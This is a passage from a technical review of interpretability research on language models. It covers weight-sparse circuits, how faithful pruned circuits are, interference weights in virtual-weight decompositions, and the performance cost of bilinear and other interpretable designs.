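A Python string must close with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. In this task, the two versions of a text differ only in the opening quote, which shares a token with the bracket before it, as in `("` or `('`. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for the task with 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer are used. A quote detector is positive for both kinds of opening quote, and a quote classifier is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last position is always positive, so the head attends to the token the detector marks and copies the classifier's value. That value raises the logit of the closing double quote if it is positive and of the closing single quote if it is negative.

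Suppose (with invented numbers) that the head puts 97% of its attention on the opening quote. If the classifier is +1 there and 0 elsewhere, the last position receives +0.97. If the opening quote were single instead of double, the last position would receive −0.97.

The two neurons and the key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few edges, the researchers are optimistic that someone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Some but not all of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning across the whole training distribution.

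### Counting brackets and tracking a variable

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. One attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text and averages a channel that is active at each opening bracket. The result is roughly

$$\text{depth signal} = \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

and a later head uses its softmax as a threshold on this signal. For a text of 20 tokens, a flat list gives 1/20 = 0.05 and a nested list gives 2/20 = 0.10, so a threshold of 0.075 would separate them.

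The researchers predicted two mistakes from the fact that averaging is a poor way to count. A nested list in a 40-token text also gives 0.05, so the model should treat it as flat. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make a flat list look nested. The model made both mistakes, and the researchers confirmed the failure on long lists in the unpruned model. I think this is the best evidence in the study, because the explanation predicted errors that nobody had used to find the circuit. However, the explanation covers only 6 channels, which have 283 edges to the rest of the network. It leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 edges.

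In the variable-tracking task, the model has to retain whether a variable named `current` is a set or a string, because a set should be followed by `.add` and a string by `+=`. When the text contains `current = set()`, one head copies the name `current` into the position of `set()`. When `current` appears again, a second head uses the name to find that position and copies the type from it. As in an induction head, the second head's keys use information that the first head copied from an earlier token.

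This explanation is partial because it describes what the two heads move between positions but doesn't assign a separate meaning to each of the seven channels they use. Gao and colleagues say that in the more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things. The seven channels have 100 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could understand the circuit without examples of the task. The variable also has the same name in every example, so the task doesn't test how the model would keep several variables apart. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, says that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

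### Circuit size and capability

To compare sparse and dense models fairly, Gao and colleagues chose one of each with the same loss on the training distribution and pruned both. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss.

Making a model sparser without changing its size shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. A larger model can have smaller circuits and also predict better. If the network gets wider while the number of nonzero weights stays the same, each neuron has fewer connections, and these can be selected from a larger set of possible connections during training. The tested models had 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights, out of as many as 1.9 billion in total. Training on more text also improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

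The researchers who trained weight-sparse models could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge. These models need a lot of compute, partly because some neurons stop working during training and partly because the gradients are still dense. In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the approach's developers says that zero weights are a straightforward way to rule out interference weights, but come at "a terrible cost". The developer sees having to train a special model as a downside to accept in exchange for clean circuits. The researchers also tried to link sparse models to existing dense ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a sparse model to test interpretability methods against known answers, and acknowledges that the model's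 small capacity limits how varied and abstract the recoverable features can be.

It matters that the weights are sparse during training, because deleting connections from a finished network apparently doesn't reorganise its computation into smaller parts. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) prunes trained vision transformers. In one of them, the pruned versions' circuits had 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights than the dense version's, but more nodes on average.

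### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A circuit can solve a task without working the way the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced much of the OpenAI study and then looked for such cases. Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer transformers on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. In the sparse models, between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero.

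The three tasks were in English. One was to choose "he" or "she" after a clause about a named person. Another used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. The third was to choose between a full stop and a question mark. All three sparse models had smaller circuits on the two pronoun tasks. Two of them also had smaller circuits on the punctuation task, but the difference was not as large. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

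Drori then found several ways in which they misled:

- **A nonsense task.** Drori changed the first task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the method does distinguish the two, but a circuit that does nonsense with 30 nodes is worrying.
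- **Missing attention.** In the original model, one head attended strongly to the person's name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and got away with it because the remaining value channels were active almost only on names.
- **Changed roles.** One node in a circuit was negative on female names, but in the original model it was positive on male names. Another recognised questions in the circuit but not in the original model.
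- **Different behaviour on new sentences.** The pruning examples for the second task always paired a man with a woman. A circuit can solve them by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both have the same gender. The model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it must have been using something like the first rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those found only the second rule.

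Normalisation may help pruned circuits do a task without working the way the full model does. Suppose a node adds 1 to a residual stream of size 20. If pruning shrinks the stream to size 4, the node's contribution after the final normalisation is five times as large as before. When Drori fixed the normalisation at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They followed the right rule more often in one model but less often in another, so the change did not fully solve the problem.

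Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is a good idea. The results also don't show that the OpenAI circuits have the same faults. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, and later conceded that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. One person who replied to the post was surprised by this, having generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits, but called the evidence of changed roles "very crisp".

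Another reply describes how pruning can go wrong. Suppose two nodes add +2 and −2 to the same logit. Deleting both changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant, although deleting either one alone would change the prediction. A search through thousands of nodes has many chances to find such cancellations. The commenter suggests switching off whichever subset of the discarded nodes makes the loss highest. If the loss stays low even then, the circuit's performance can't depend on a lucky combination of deletions.

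Gao and colleagues themselves warned that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Their sufficiency and necessity tests both measure performance on the task, so a node can pass both while doing something different in the full model. This is less of a concern for the bracket predictions because the researchers checked one of them on the unpruned network.

### Testing one weight at a time

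In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set a single weight to zero, run the model on ordinary text without pruning the rest of it, and find the tokens where its predictions change most. A language model then writes short Python functions intended to describe where these changes occur.

To score a description $f$, the researchers restore the weight only where $f$ says it matters. If $\text{CE}_0$ is the model's normal loss, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $\text{CE}_f$ the loss with it restored at the described places, then

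$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}$$

A description of when a weight matters is good if restoring the weight only where the description applies recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The description must also apply to at most half of all positions. One weight in the OpenAI model passed this test perfectly with the description "the token is `import` or `from`".

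The researchers tested each description on new text, and then more strictly on ten separate samples:

| Model | Weights that pass on new text | Weights that pass reliably on ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The rates count only nonzero weights, and most of these failed even in sparse models, which did better than dense ones. The claim that people can explain "the great majority" of parameters in sparse models depends on including the zeros, which make up about 98 or 99% of them. Part of the difference between sparse and dense models may come from measurement, since removing a single weight from a dense model seldom changes the loss enough to measure well. Still, sparse models did better among weights with similar effects.

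A description that passes specifies when a weight matters, but not what it computes. The Python functions mostly test one token or its neighbours, so weights that depend on meaning or on distant text will tend to fail even if their role is simple.

### Earlier interpretable designs

Before the work on weight sparsity, Anthropic researchers tried to build interpretability into a language model with softmax linear units, an activation function they introduced in 2022. It makes neurons in a layer compete with one another. More neurons then respond to a single recognisable concept, and the model predicts about as well as before. But the change also made some features harder to see, and Anthropic later turned to sparse autoencoders, which researchers can train on an unmodified model.

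Backpack models, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, give each word several "sense vectors". A transformer computes how much weight each sense vector gets, and the weighted sum determines the logits. For given weights, editing a sense vector therefore changes the logits in a predictable way. But the transformer that computes the weights is as hard to interpret as any other, and the leading language models have not adopted the design.

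### Linear neurons behind a sparse gate

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaces MLP layers with large collections of single neurons that have no activation function. For each token, a gating network picks 8 neurons from each collection. The output is

$$y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{selected}} g_i\, w_i^{\text{out}}\,(w_i^{\text{in}}\cdot z)$$

where $z$ is the layer's input and $g_i$ is the score that the gating network gave neuron $i$. This is a very fine-grained mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the model's weights. In the largest models, the layer uses less than 0.1% of its weights for each token.

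Schug compared models of up to 4 billion weights under four fixed budgets of training computation. The new layer predicted text better than ordinary MLPs and was competitive with other mixtures of experts. Adding an activation function to each neuron made its predictions worse. In models with 1.2 billion weights, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 18.2 without an activation function and 20.6 to 21.1 with one, a difference in loss of about 0.13 to 0.15 nats.

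Schug's explanation is that selecting neurons already makes the layer nonlinear, so it doesn't need another source of nonlinearity. Each selected neuron also multiplies its score $g_i$, which depends on the input, by another number computed from the same input, much as a bilinear layer does. Perhaps activation functions hurt because they suppress some of the few neurons the gate has chosen.

Once we know the gating scores, the layer is a linear map built from a handful of neurons. A ReLU layer is also linear once we know which neurons are on, so the practical benefit is that the list of active neurons is very short. Schug used this list to compare the layer's computations at different tokens in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Tokens with similar gating scores often had related meanings. For example, the scores at "dog" resembled those at other animals, and the scores at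 names resembled those at pronouns, but the nearest matches for "wore" had no apparent connection to it.

Schug also studied factual recall by patching, or replacing part of the model's internal computation in one run with the corresponding part from another. Schug patched the selected circuits at one layer at a time and at all layers together, measured the effect on the model's answer, and concluded that the circuits play a causal role in recalling facts. This shows that the circuits matter for recall, but not what each neuron in them contributes.

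### Attention values between 0 and 1

*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) changes what attention heads copy. A head's value normally consists of unrestricted numbers, which are hard to interpret one by one. Oskin passes them through a sigmoid, which keeps each number between 0 and 1, so that each one, called a channel, can represent how strongly some feature is present. Additional training terms encourage channels to respond in few contexts and to stay close to 0 or 1.

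Oskin first tried to make each head's output correspond directly to vocabulary tokens, but the values collapsed to constants that did not depend on the text. Leaving the output free and restricting only the values worked better. In five designs with 125 million weights, 44 to 62% of value channels became selective detectors, and accuracy on tests of word prediction and grammar was close to that of an ordinary model.

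Oskin then combined a variant of this attention with MLP replacements based on fuzzy logic, in which the intersection of two values $A$ and $B$ between 0 and 1 is $AB$ and their difference is $A(1-B)$. Given "it was the best of times, it was the", the model produced "worst". Oskin traced much of this prediction to the intersection of a detector for superlatives and one for negation. If the detectors output 0.9 and 0.8, for example, their intersection would be 0.72.

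The operation is certain, but the names of the detectors are interpretations. Oskin also still found channels with several meanings. The clearest gain is in attention, because Oskin had already found interpretable MLP neurons in an ordinary model given the same text, where neurons for superlatives and for negative words combined to produce "worst". The gain in attention is mainly in the deeper layers, since early attention channels became constant in the combined model. Each result comes from a single training run.

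### Circuits that a solver can check

None of these designs proves that an explanation is correct. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses a solver, a program that either proves a statement holds for every input in a specified set or returns an input for which it fails. One experiment tested a simple quote-matching rule based on the OpenAI sparse circuits. The rule agreed with every example used to choose it, but the solver found that it failed on the input `!`, `"`, `!`, where the circuit chose a single quote and the rule chose a double quote.

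Solvers work best with addition, comparison and piecewise linear functions. Somani therefore trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small with LeakyReLU, which is piecewise linear, and sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero. For scores of 2, 0 and 0, softmax gives the first token 79% of the attention, while sparsemax gives it 100%. Somani then removed normalisation through further training. The final loss was about 0.07 nats higher than a comparable standard model's.

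Finding a small exact circuit in this model was difficult. The best candidate for quote matching had 17 edges and got 511 of 512 new prompts right. On a similar task with brackets, the circuit made mistakes until it included all 144 attention heads. Somani eventually replaced a head with a short program that uses the tokens and their positions to determine where to attend, and then adjusted only the weights that carry information through it.

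The resulting circuit runs from the embedding through one MLP layer and the program to the logits. On a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, Somani verified four properties:

- The circuit always chooses the correct quote.
- Irrelevant changes to the text don't affect its choice.
- Removing any of its three edges causes errors.
- Its choice doesn't change if every entry of the final residual stream moves by up to 0.01.

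The proof covers only the choice between two quotes on these prompts, and Somani reports an input outside the list where the circuit fails. The proof also describes a circuit that Somani partly built, and the full model can do the task another way. Before the replacement, Somani switched off the two attention heads originally selected for the circuit, and the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

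## Does an exact decomposition give an explanation a person can follow?

A decomposition can account for every part of a prediction without helping a reader understand why the model made it, because the list of parts may be too long to read and the largest parts may do nothing useful. Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic measured both problems in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They expanded a whole transformer into direct connections between interpretable units, then tested how many of those connections matter.

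### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

Turner and colleagues trained a small transformer on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. It has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 1,024 ReLU neurons, and no normalisation or biases. In this model, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions".

The model's tokens and logits need no interpretation because each corresponds to a known piece of text. Its MLP neurons do need interpretation because they often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a transcoder, a layer that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. A transcoder has more units than the MLP, but only a few are active at a time. Theirs has 4,096 units, called features, and each activates only when its input exceeds a learned threshold.

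Multiplying the matrices between two units gives the virtual weight connecting them. With 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, 4,096 features, 4,096 logits and four heads, the counts are as follows.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to logits | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position to features | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Earlier token or position to logits, through a head | 83.9 million |
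| Earlier token or position to features, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Attention scores between two tokens or positions | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the number of weights in the transformer. The expansion is exact apart from the transcoder's error. For each token, the researchers take the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's, pass it through the unembedding and add the result to the logits. With this correction, the expanded model makes the same predictions as the original. But no virtual weight accounts for the correction, so that part of each prediction stays unexplained.

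### Completing ACETYLCHOLINE

The training text includes academic titles in capitals, and the model has learned to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After "IN", it predicts the final "E". Turner and colleagues computed what each of three paths adds to the logits at this point, and none of them ranks "E" first:

- The direct path, from the current token and its position, gives its highest score to " Mrs".
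- The attention path gives its highest score to "ely", which is in lower case although the rest of the word is in capitals.
- The MLP path gives its highest score to "ATION", which would make ACETYLCHOLINATION, a word that doesn't exist.

The model predicts "E" because all three paths score it fairly high. Some invented numbers show how this works:

| | "E" | " Mrs" | "ely" | "ATION" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
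| Direct path | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention path | 3 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| MLP path | 3 | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| Logit | 9 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Among these four tokens, softmax gives "E" a probability of 95%. The sum is correct, but a reader can't tell from it whether the high score for " Mrs" reflects something useful the model has learned or is just noise. The same is true of "utions", which gets the largest weight from the token "IN" itself, before the position's contribution is added. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so its high weight is noise.

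### Why a trained model has useless connections

The direct weights from tokens to logits form a table of 16.8 million entries, but the model computes them from two matrices with about 2.1 million weights, so training can't set each entry separately. For example, changing the embedding of "IN" to lower the score of "utions" also changes the scores of other tokens after "IN".

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this effect in much smaller networks. Their simplest network squeezes a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and tries to recover it:

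$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Here $U = W^\top W$ is the table of virtual weights. Ideally each feature would affect only itself, so $U$ would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Three features stored in two dimensions, as arrows 120 degrees apart, give this instead:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

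The six entries of −½ exist only because two dimensions are too few. They are interference weights.

The researchers then trained two networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, starting from different random weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Discarding small weights more or less isolates the real ones in these toy networks, but not in language models. In earlier work at Anthropic, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) had real and interference weights of similar size.

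Olah and colleagues trained a second toy model to imitate a random set of connections among 128 features, using only 16 dimensions, to reproduce this overlap. The two kinds of weight did overlap, but they couldn't get all the behaviour they wanted in fully trained networks. They present the work as preliminary and ask readers to treat all of it with low confidence.

Turner and colleagues also compare two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a weight and the value it would have if the model had room for every feature. The second is the change in loss when the weight is removed. They use the second because they want to classify individual weights in a trained model.

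### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output, for better or worse. Let $a$ list what the weight adds to each logit, and let $p$ list the model's probabilities for the next token. Then

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[a^\top F a\big], \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

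where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens of text. The expression $a^\top F a$ is the variance of $a$ under the probabilities $p$. It is zero if the weight adds the same amount to every logit, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. Half of this variance approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the output with the weight and the output without it.

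If the weight affects only the logit of token $j$, the formula becomes

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the unit that the weight comes from. For a direct weight from "IN", $s$ is 1 when the current token is "IN" and 0 otherwise. Suppose one weight from "IN" has size 1 and goes to a token with probability 0.5. At each "IN" it contributes ½ × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125 nats. Another weight has size 2 but goes to a token with probability 0.0001, and contributes about 0.0002 nats. The second weight is twice as large and about 600 times less effective.

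Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the researchers remove the weight. If $t$ is the token that actually comes next, a weight to logit $j$ has

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\Big]$$

The last part counts only when token $j$ really does come next. With $w = 1$ and $p_j = 0.5$, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.62 nats where token $j$ follows and lowers it by 0.38 nats where it doesn't. The weight therefore helps on average if token $j$ follows more than 38% of the time. (This assumes that $p_j$ is the same each time.)

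For "utions" after "IN", the last part is always zero and the logarithm is always negative, so the formula makes this positive weight harmful wherever it has any effect.

Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to determine which effect is larger. The researchers could compute effectiveness for all 331 million weights in one pass over 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes much more computation for the weights that feed features or attention scores, so they estimated it for samples of those weights, using a billion tokens.

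### Reading the weights in a better order

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness gives a much more sensible list. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top entries are also plausible endings in capital letters. The weight to "utions" drops far down the list because it is about 1,000 times less effective than the top weights.

A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to whether it helps. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights go to a Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. Another feature responds to word endings in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights go to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves these down the list but leaves some quite harmful weights among the helpful ones.

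A feature that activates on newlines inside blocks of declarations, where a program in a language such as Java lists its variables and functions, shows why a better order may not be enough. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but positions also affect the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Their sum is roughly constant and at most about 30% of what the feature needs to activate, so looking only at the largest weights would give the wrong impression that the feature detects how far along a token is.

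The newline token has only a weak positive weight to the feature, and the strongest negative weights come from spaces and other whitespace. Turner and colleagues worked out that attention pushes the feature to activate at newlines and other whitespace alike, by bringing in information from earlier code tokens such as "public". The negative weights keep the feature off or only weakly active at other whitespace, so it activates strongly only on newlines.

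Effectiveness identified the right weights, but the researchers still had to add up two families of connections and read example texts to find out what the feature was doing. Although each virtual weight was exact, the explanation came from seeing which weights cancel and which matter only in combination.

### How many weights remain

Most of the weights can be removed with little damage if the least effective go first. Removing the bottom 70% raises the model's loss on new text by about 0.01 nats, and removing the bottom 85% raises it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights first works much worse. Anthropic researchers had already seen many unused virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a full-size model, but hadn't related these to the loss.

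The remaining 15% come to about 50 million weights, 17 times as many as the transformer has. Keeping only 1% (roughly the transformer's size) instead of 15% makes the predictions much worse.

Effectiveness may be the wrong criterion for choosing weights. To check, Turner and colleagues estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights and found that 47.6% of them helped on average. That would mean about 158 million helpful weights in the whole model. This figure overstates the problem because it counts any weight with a positive average, however small. With a billion tokens of text, even a negligible effect can be statistically significant.

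A fairer measure is how many weights account for most of the benefit. The researchers summed the positive helpfulness values in the sample and estimated that keeping 2.43% of all weights would preserve 90% of the total, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. The smaller share is about 8 million weights. Reading them at one per second would take more than a year of 40-hour weeks and would give an incomplete account of a one-layer model that predicts text rather poorly.

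These estimates come from removing one weight at a time. Removing millions together could have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of the individual effects. The researchers didn't build the 2.43% model, because they would first have needed to know the helpfulness of every weight.

Interference only slightly worsens the model's predictions. In the sample, the harmful weights added up to about 8% of the helpful weights' contribution. Removing them would do more to make the model readable than to improve its predictions.

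But an explanation without interference weights no longer describes the model exactly. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. If so, a person looking for such failures would need the connections that the explanation leaves out. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably mostly ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced. They suggest that the answer may determine whether anyone can explain a model's weights as a whole.

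### Dense in one basis, sparse in another

Turner and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the basis, the set of units between which they compute the weights. They doubt that ranking the same weights differently would give a much shorter list, but think that using different units might, for example if the model groups tokens by language or part of speech.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Take a vocabulary of four tokens: an English noun, an English verb, a French noun and a French verb. The model follows two rules. It adds 2 to the score of a next token in the same language and subtracts 2 otherwise. It also adds 1 if the next token is the other part of speech and subtracts 1 if it is the same. With rows for the current token and columns for the next one, both in the order just given, the table of weights is

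$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & -3 & -1 \\ 3 & 1 & -1 & -3 \\ -3 & -1 & 1 & 3 \\ -1 & -3 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

All 16 entries in the table are nonzero, and each is needed to follow the rules. For example, after an English noun, the full table gives another English noun a score two points higher than a French verb, but deleting the eight smallest entries makes the two scores equal.

Now describe each token by its language (+1 for English, −1 for French) and its part of speech (+1 for a noun, −1 for a verb). This gives two lists, $\ell = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $q = (1, -1, 1, -1)$, and

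$$M = 2\,\ell\ell^\top - q\,q^\top$$

With language and part of speech as the units, the table for the same model has two nonzero entries, 2 and −1, which are the two rules. Someone who measured helpfulness token by token would have found 16 useful weights and wrongly concluded that the model had no simple structure.

So the large number of helpful weights doesn't rule out a short explanation, but it isn't evidence that one exists either. Singular value decomposition can find a basis that makes any table sparse. It would reduce the 21 million direct weights to the logits to at most 256 numbers, because the residual stream has 256 dimensions. But specifying the directions that go with those numbers takes another 2.4 million numbers, and people might not be able to name the directions. The two rules above are easy to follow because readers already know what French is and what a verb is.

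The same units also have to work for several tables at once, because tokens affect logits, features and attention scores. A grouping that simplifies one table may complicate another. Researchers can't freely mix the transcoder's features either, because each feature has its own threshold and a mixture would not activate in the same way.

Polynomial models avoid the thresholds but have a similar difficulty. The layer-by-layer algorithm of Dooms and colleagues lets researchers delete many directions, which leaves fewer units to interpret. But the connections between the remaining units are still dense, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge in an online discussion of their similarity measure. This density makes it hard to describe later features in terms of earlier ones. Rotating the directions reduces the number of units and connections somewhat, but the directions have to stay at right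 angles to each other, which limits the reduction.

### Redwood's attempt to split predictions by order

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into the problem of too many terms in 2022. It never published the work, but Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe it in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Greenblatt wanted to know how transformers with two to four layers predict whether the next word is "is" or "was". This behaviour is hard to explain because the choice between these words accounts for a relatively large part of a small model's loss, and almost anything in a text can affect it.

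Greenblatt wrote the model's preference as a sum of terms of increasing order. A first-order term is the effect of a single word, a second-order term is an adjustment for a pair of words, and so on. Suppose "yesterday" alone adds 2 to the score of "was", "had" alone adds 1, and the two together add 2.5. The second-order term for the pair is then −0.5. He made more progress with polynomial language models than with the usual architecture, because they made some of the decompositions easier.

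He found very many small heuristics. Some added up the effects of single words, others subtracted an adjustment, and in one, a head attended more to a word if it was capitalised. The MLP layers also had effects he couldn't summarise. He recalls finding no clear way to write all this down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

The amount of computation was a separate obstacle. A text of 1,000 tokens contains about half a million pairs of tokens but 8.3 trillion sets of five, and the many entries in each token's vector multiply the number of coefficients further. Redwood wrote a lot of code to make fifth-order terms practical to compute. When a reader of *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* brought up this work, Riggs replied that he didn't think Redwood had used tensor transformers, though according to Greenblatt it had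 used polynomial models. Riggs added that analysing tensor transformers in the same way would also fail, because the number of terms grows exponentially.

Greenblatt is recalling unpublished experiments and gives no numbers. He also says that he did many things that were "kind of dumb", so better methods might have found more order. The result is still worth taking seriously because of the question he chose. Shlegeris and Greenblatt complain that interpretability researchers tend to pick behaviours that are easy to explain and seldom report how much of the effect their explanation covers. An experiment can prove that a mechanism contributes to a prediction even if many other mechanisms account for most of the effect.

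Redwood had also developed a way to score existing explanations of neural networks, and Buck Shlegeris remembers being shaken by how poorly they did. Those explanations were easy enough to follow but left out much of the networks' behaviour. A full list of polynomial terms is complete, but it is too long for a person to follow.

The two doubt that a better basis would solve this. In biology, protein is a useful concept because the parts of one protein interact far more with each other than with anything else. Shlegeris thinks transformers probably have no such clusters, so any description above the level of the matrix multiplications would leave out a lot. Turner and colleagues hope that a basis exists in which most weights are dispensable. Neither side has shown it is right, and the answer could differ between models, since training affects how concentrated the connections are.

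### Could most polynomial terms be negligible?

One reply to the problem of too many terms is that trained models have low-rank structure, which means that a few directions account for most of what a layer computes. A polynomial can have an enormous number of terms and still be simple. For example,

$$(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{256})^5$$

has about 9.5 billion different terms when multiplied out, and none of them is zero. Yet anyone can follow it, because it adds up the inputs and raises the sum to the fifth power. If a trained model's polynomial is close to a short sum of such expressions, nobody needs to read the terms one by one.

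*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* gives the best evidence for this in language models, where one or two eigenvectors were enough to approximate many output features fairly well. For deeper networks, the best evidence is the three-layer digit network of Dooms and colleagues. The website of CompInterp, a research project on networks of this kind, says its researchers are extending their methods to transformers by using their "specialised low-rank structure", but this is still a plan.

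A correlation with individual features isn't enough to confirm the reply, because terms that are negligible one at a time can matter together. A million discarded terms that each change a logit by 0.00001 would change it by 10 if they all had the same sign, but typically by about 0.01 if their signs were random. The size of each term doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers would have to remove all the discarded terms at once and measure the loss on ordinary text, as Turner and colleagues did with virtual weights. They would also need to repeat this for models of different sizes, because low rank would help only in small models if the number of directions needed for a given loss grew as fast as the model.

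Even a short list of directions might not mean anything to a person. The choice between "is" and "was" would be a good test, since nobody selected it for being simple. Researchers could keep the leading directions in a polynomial language model and measure how much of the model's preference between the two words those directions reproduce. People who had seen only a description of the directions could then try to predict the model's choice in new sentences, including ones where it chooses wrongly.

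## What does a language model lose when these parts are removed or replaced?

Removing the MLPs, or replacing MLPs and softmax with products, hurts performance much less than making the weights sparse, at least in the models compared so far. Most of those models are small, and the measured drop in performance depends heavily on what researchers hold equal in the comparison.

### Replacing the MLPs

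The standard evidence on bilinear layers comes from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020). Shazeer trained a Google transformer to fill in missing stretches of web text, using eight versions of the MLP. Five of them, including SwiGLU and the bilinear layer, are gated, meaning they multiply two linear maps of the input. Gating adds an extra matrix, so Shazeer cut the hidden width of these five from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights and the computation equal.

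| Layer | Gated? | Loss after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Swish | no | 1.683 |
| GELU | no | 1.679 |
| ReLU | no | 1.677 |
| GLU (sigmoid) | yes | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | yes | 1.648 |
| ReGLU (ReLU) | yes | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU (Swish) | yes | 1.636 |
| GEGLU (GELU) | yes | 1.633 |

The bilinear layer performed better than every ungated layer and the original sigmoid gate, and slightly worse than the other three gated layers. In shorter training runs, repeats of the same design typically differed by about 0.005, so its lead of 0.029 over ReLU is probably real, but its deficit of 0.012 against SwiGLU is less certain. Most of the benefit of gating seems to come from the multiplication. Shazeer offered no explanation for the benefit, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood. Without a theory, nobody can predict whether the deficit grows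 in larger models.

Later comparisons agree with Shazeer's. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* compares six-layer models of about 30 million weights, trained on children's stories. With the same amount of text, the loss was 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss in 6% fewer passes through the data. With the same training time, the difference was only 0.001 because the bilinear layer runs faster, though the researchers warn that a better implementation of SwiGLU could change this. They also found that leaving out the constant input, which gives a bilinear layer its linear terms, did not harm their language models. Riggs trained models of about 500 million weights and found bilinear layers and SwiGLU "basically the same".

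### Removing the MLPs

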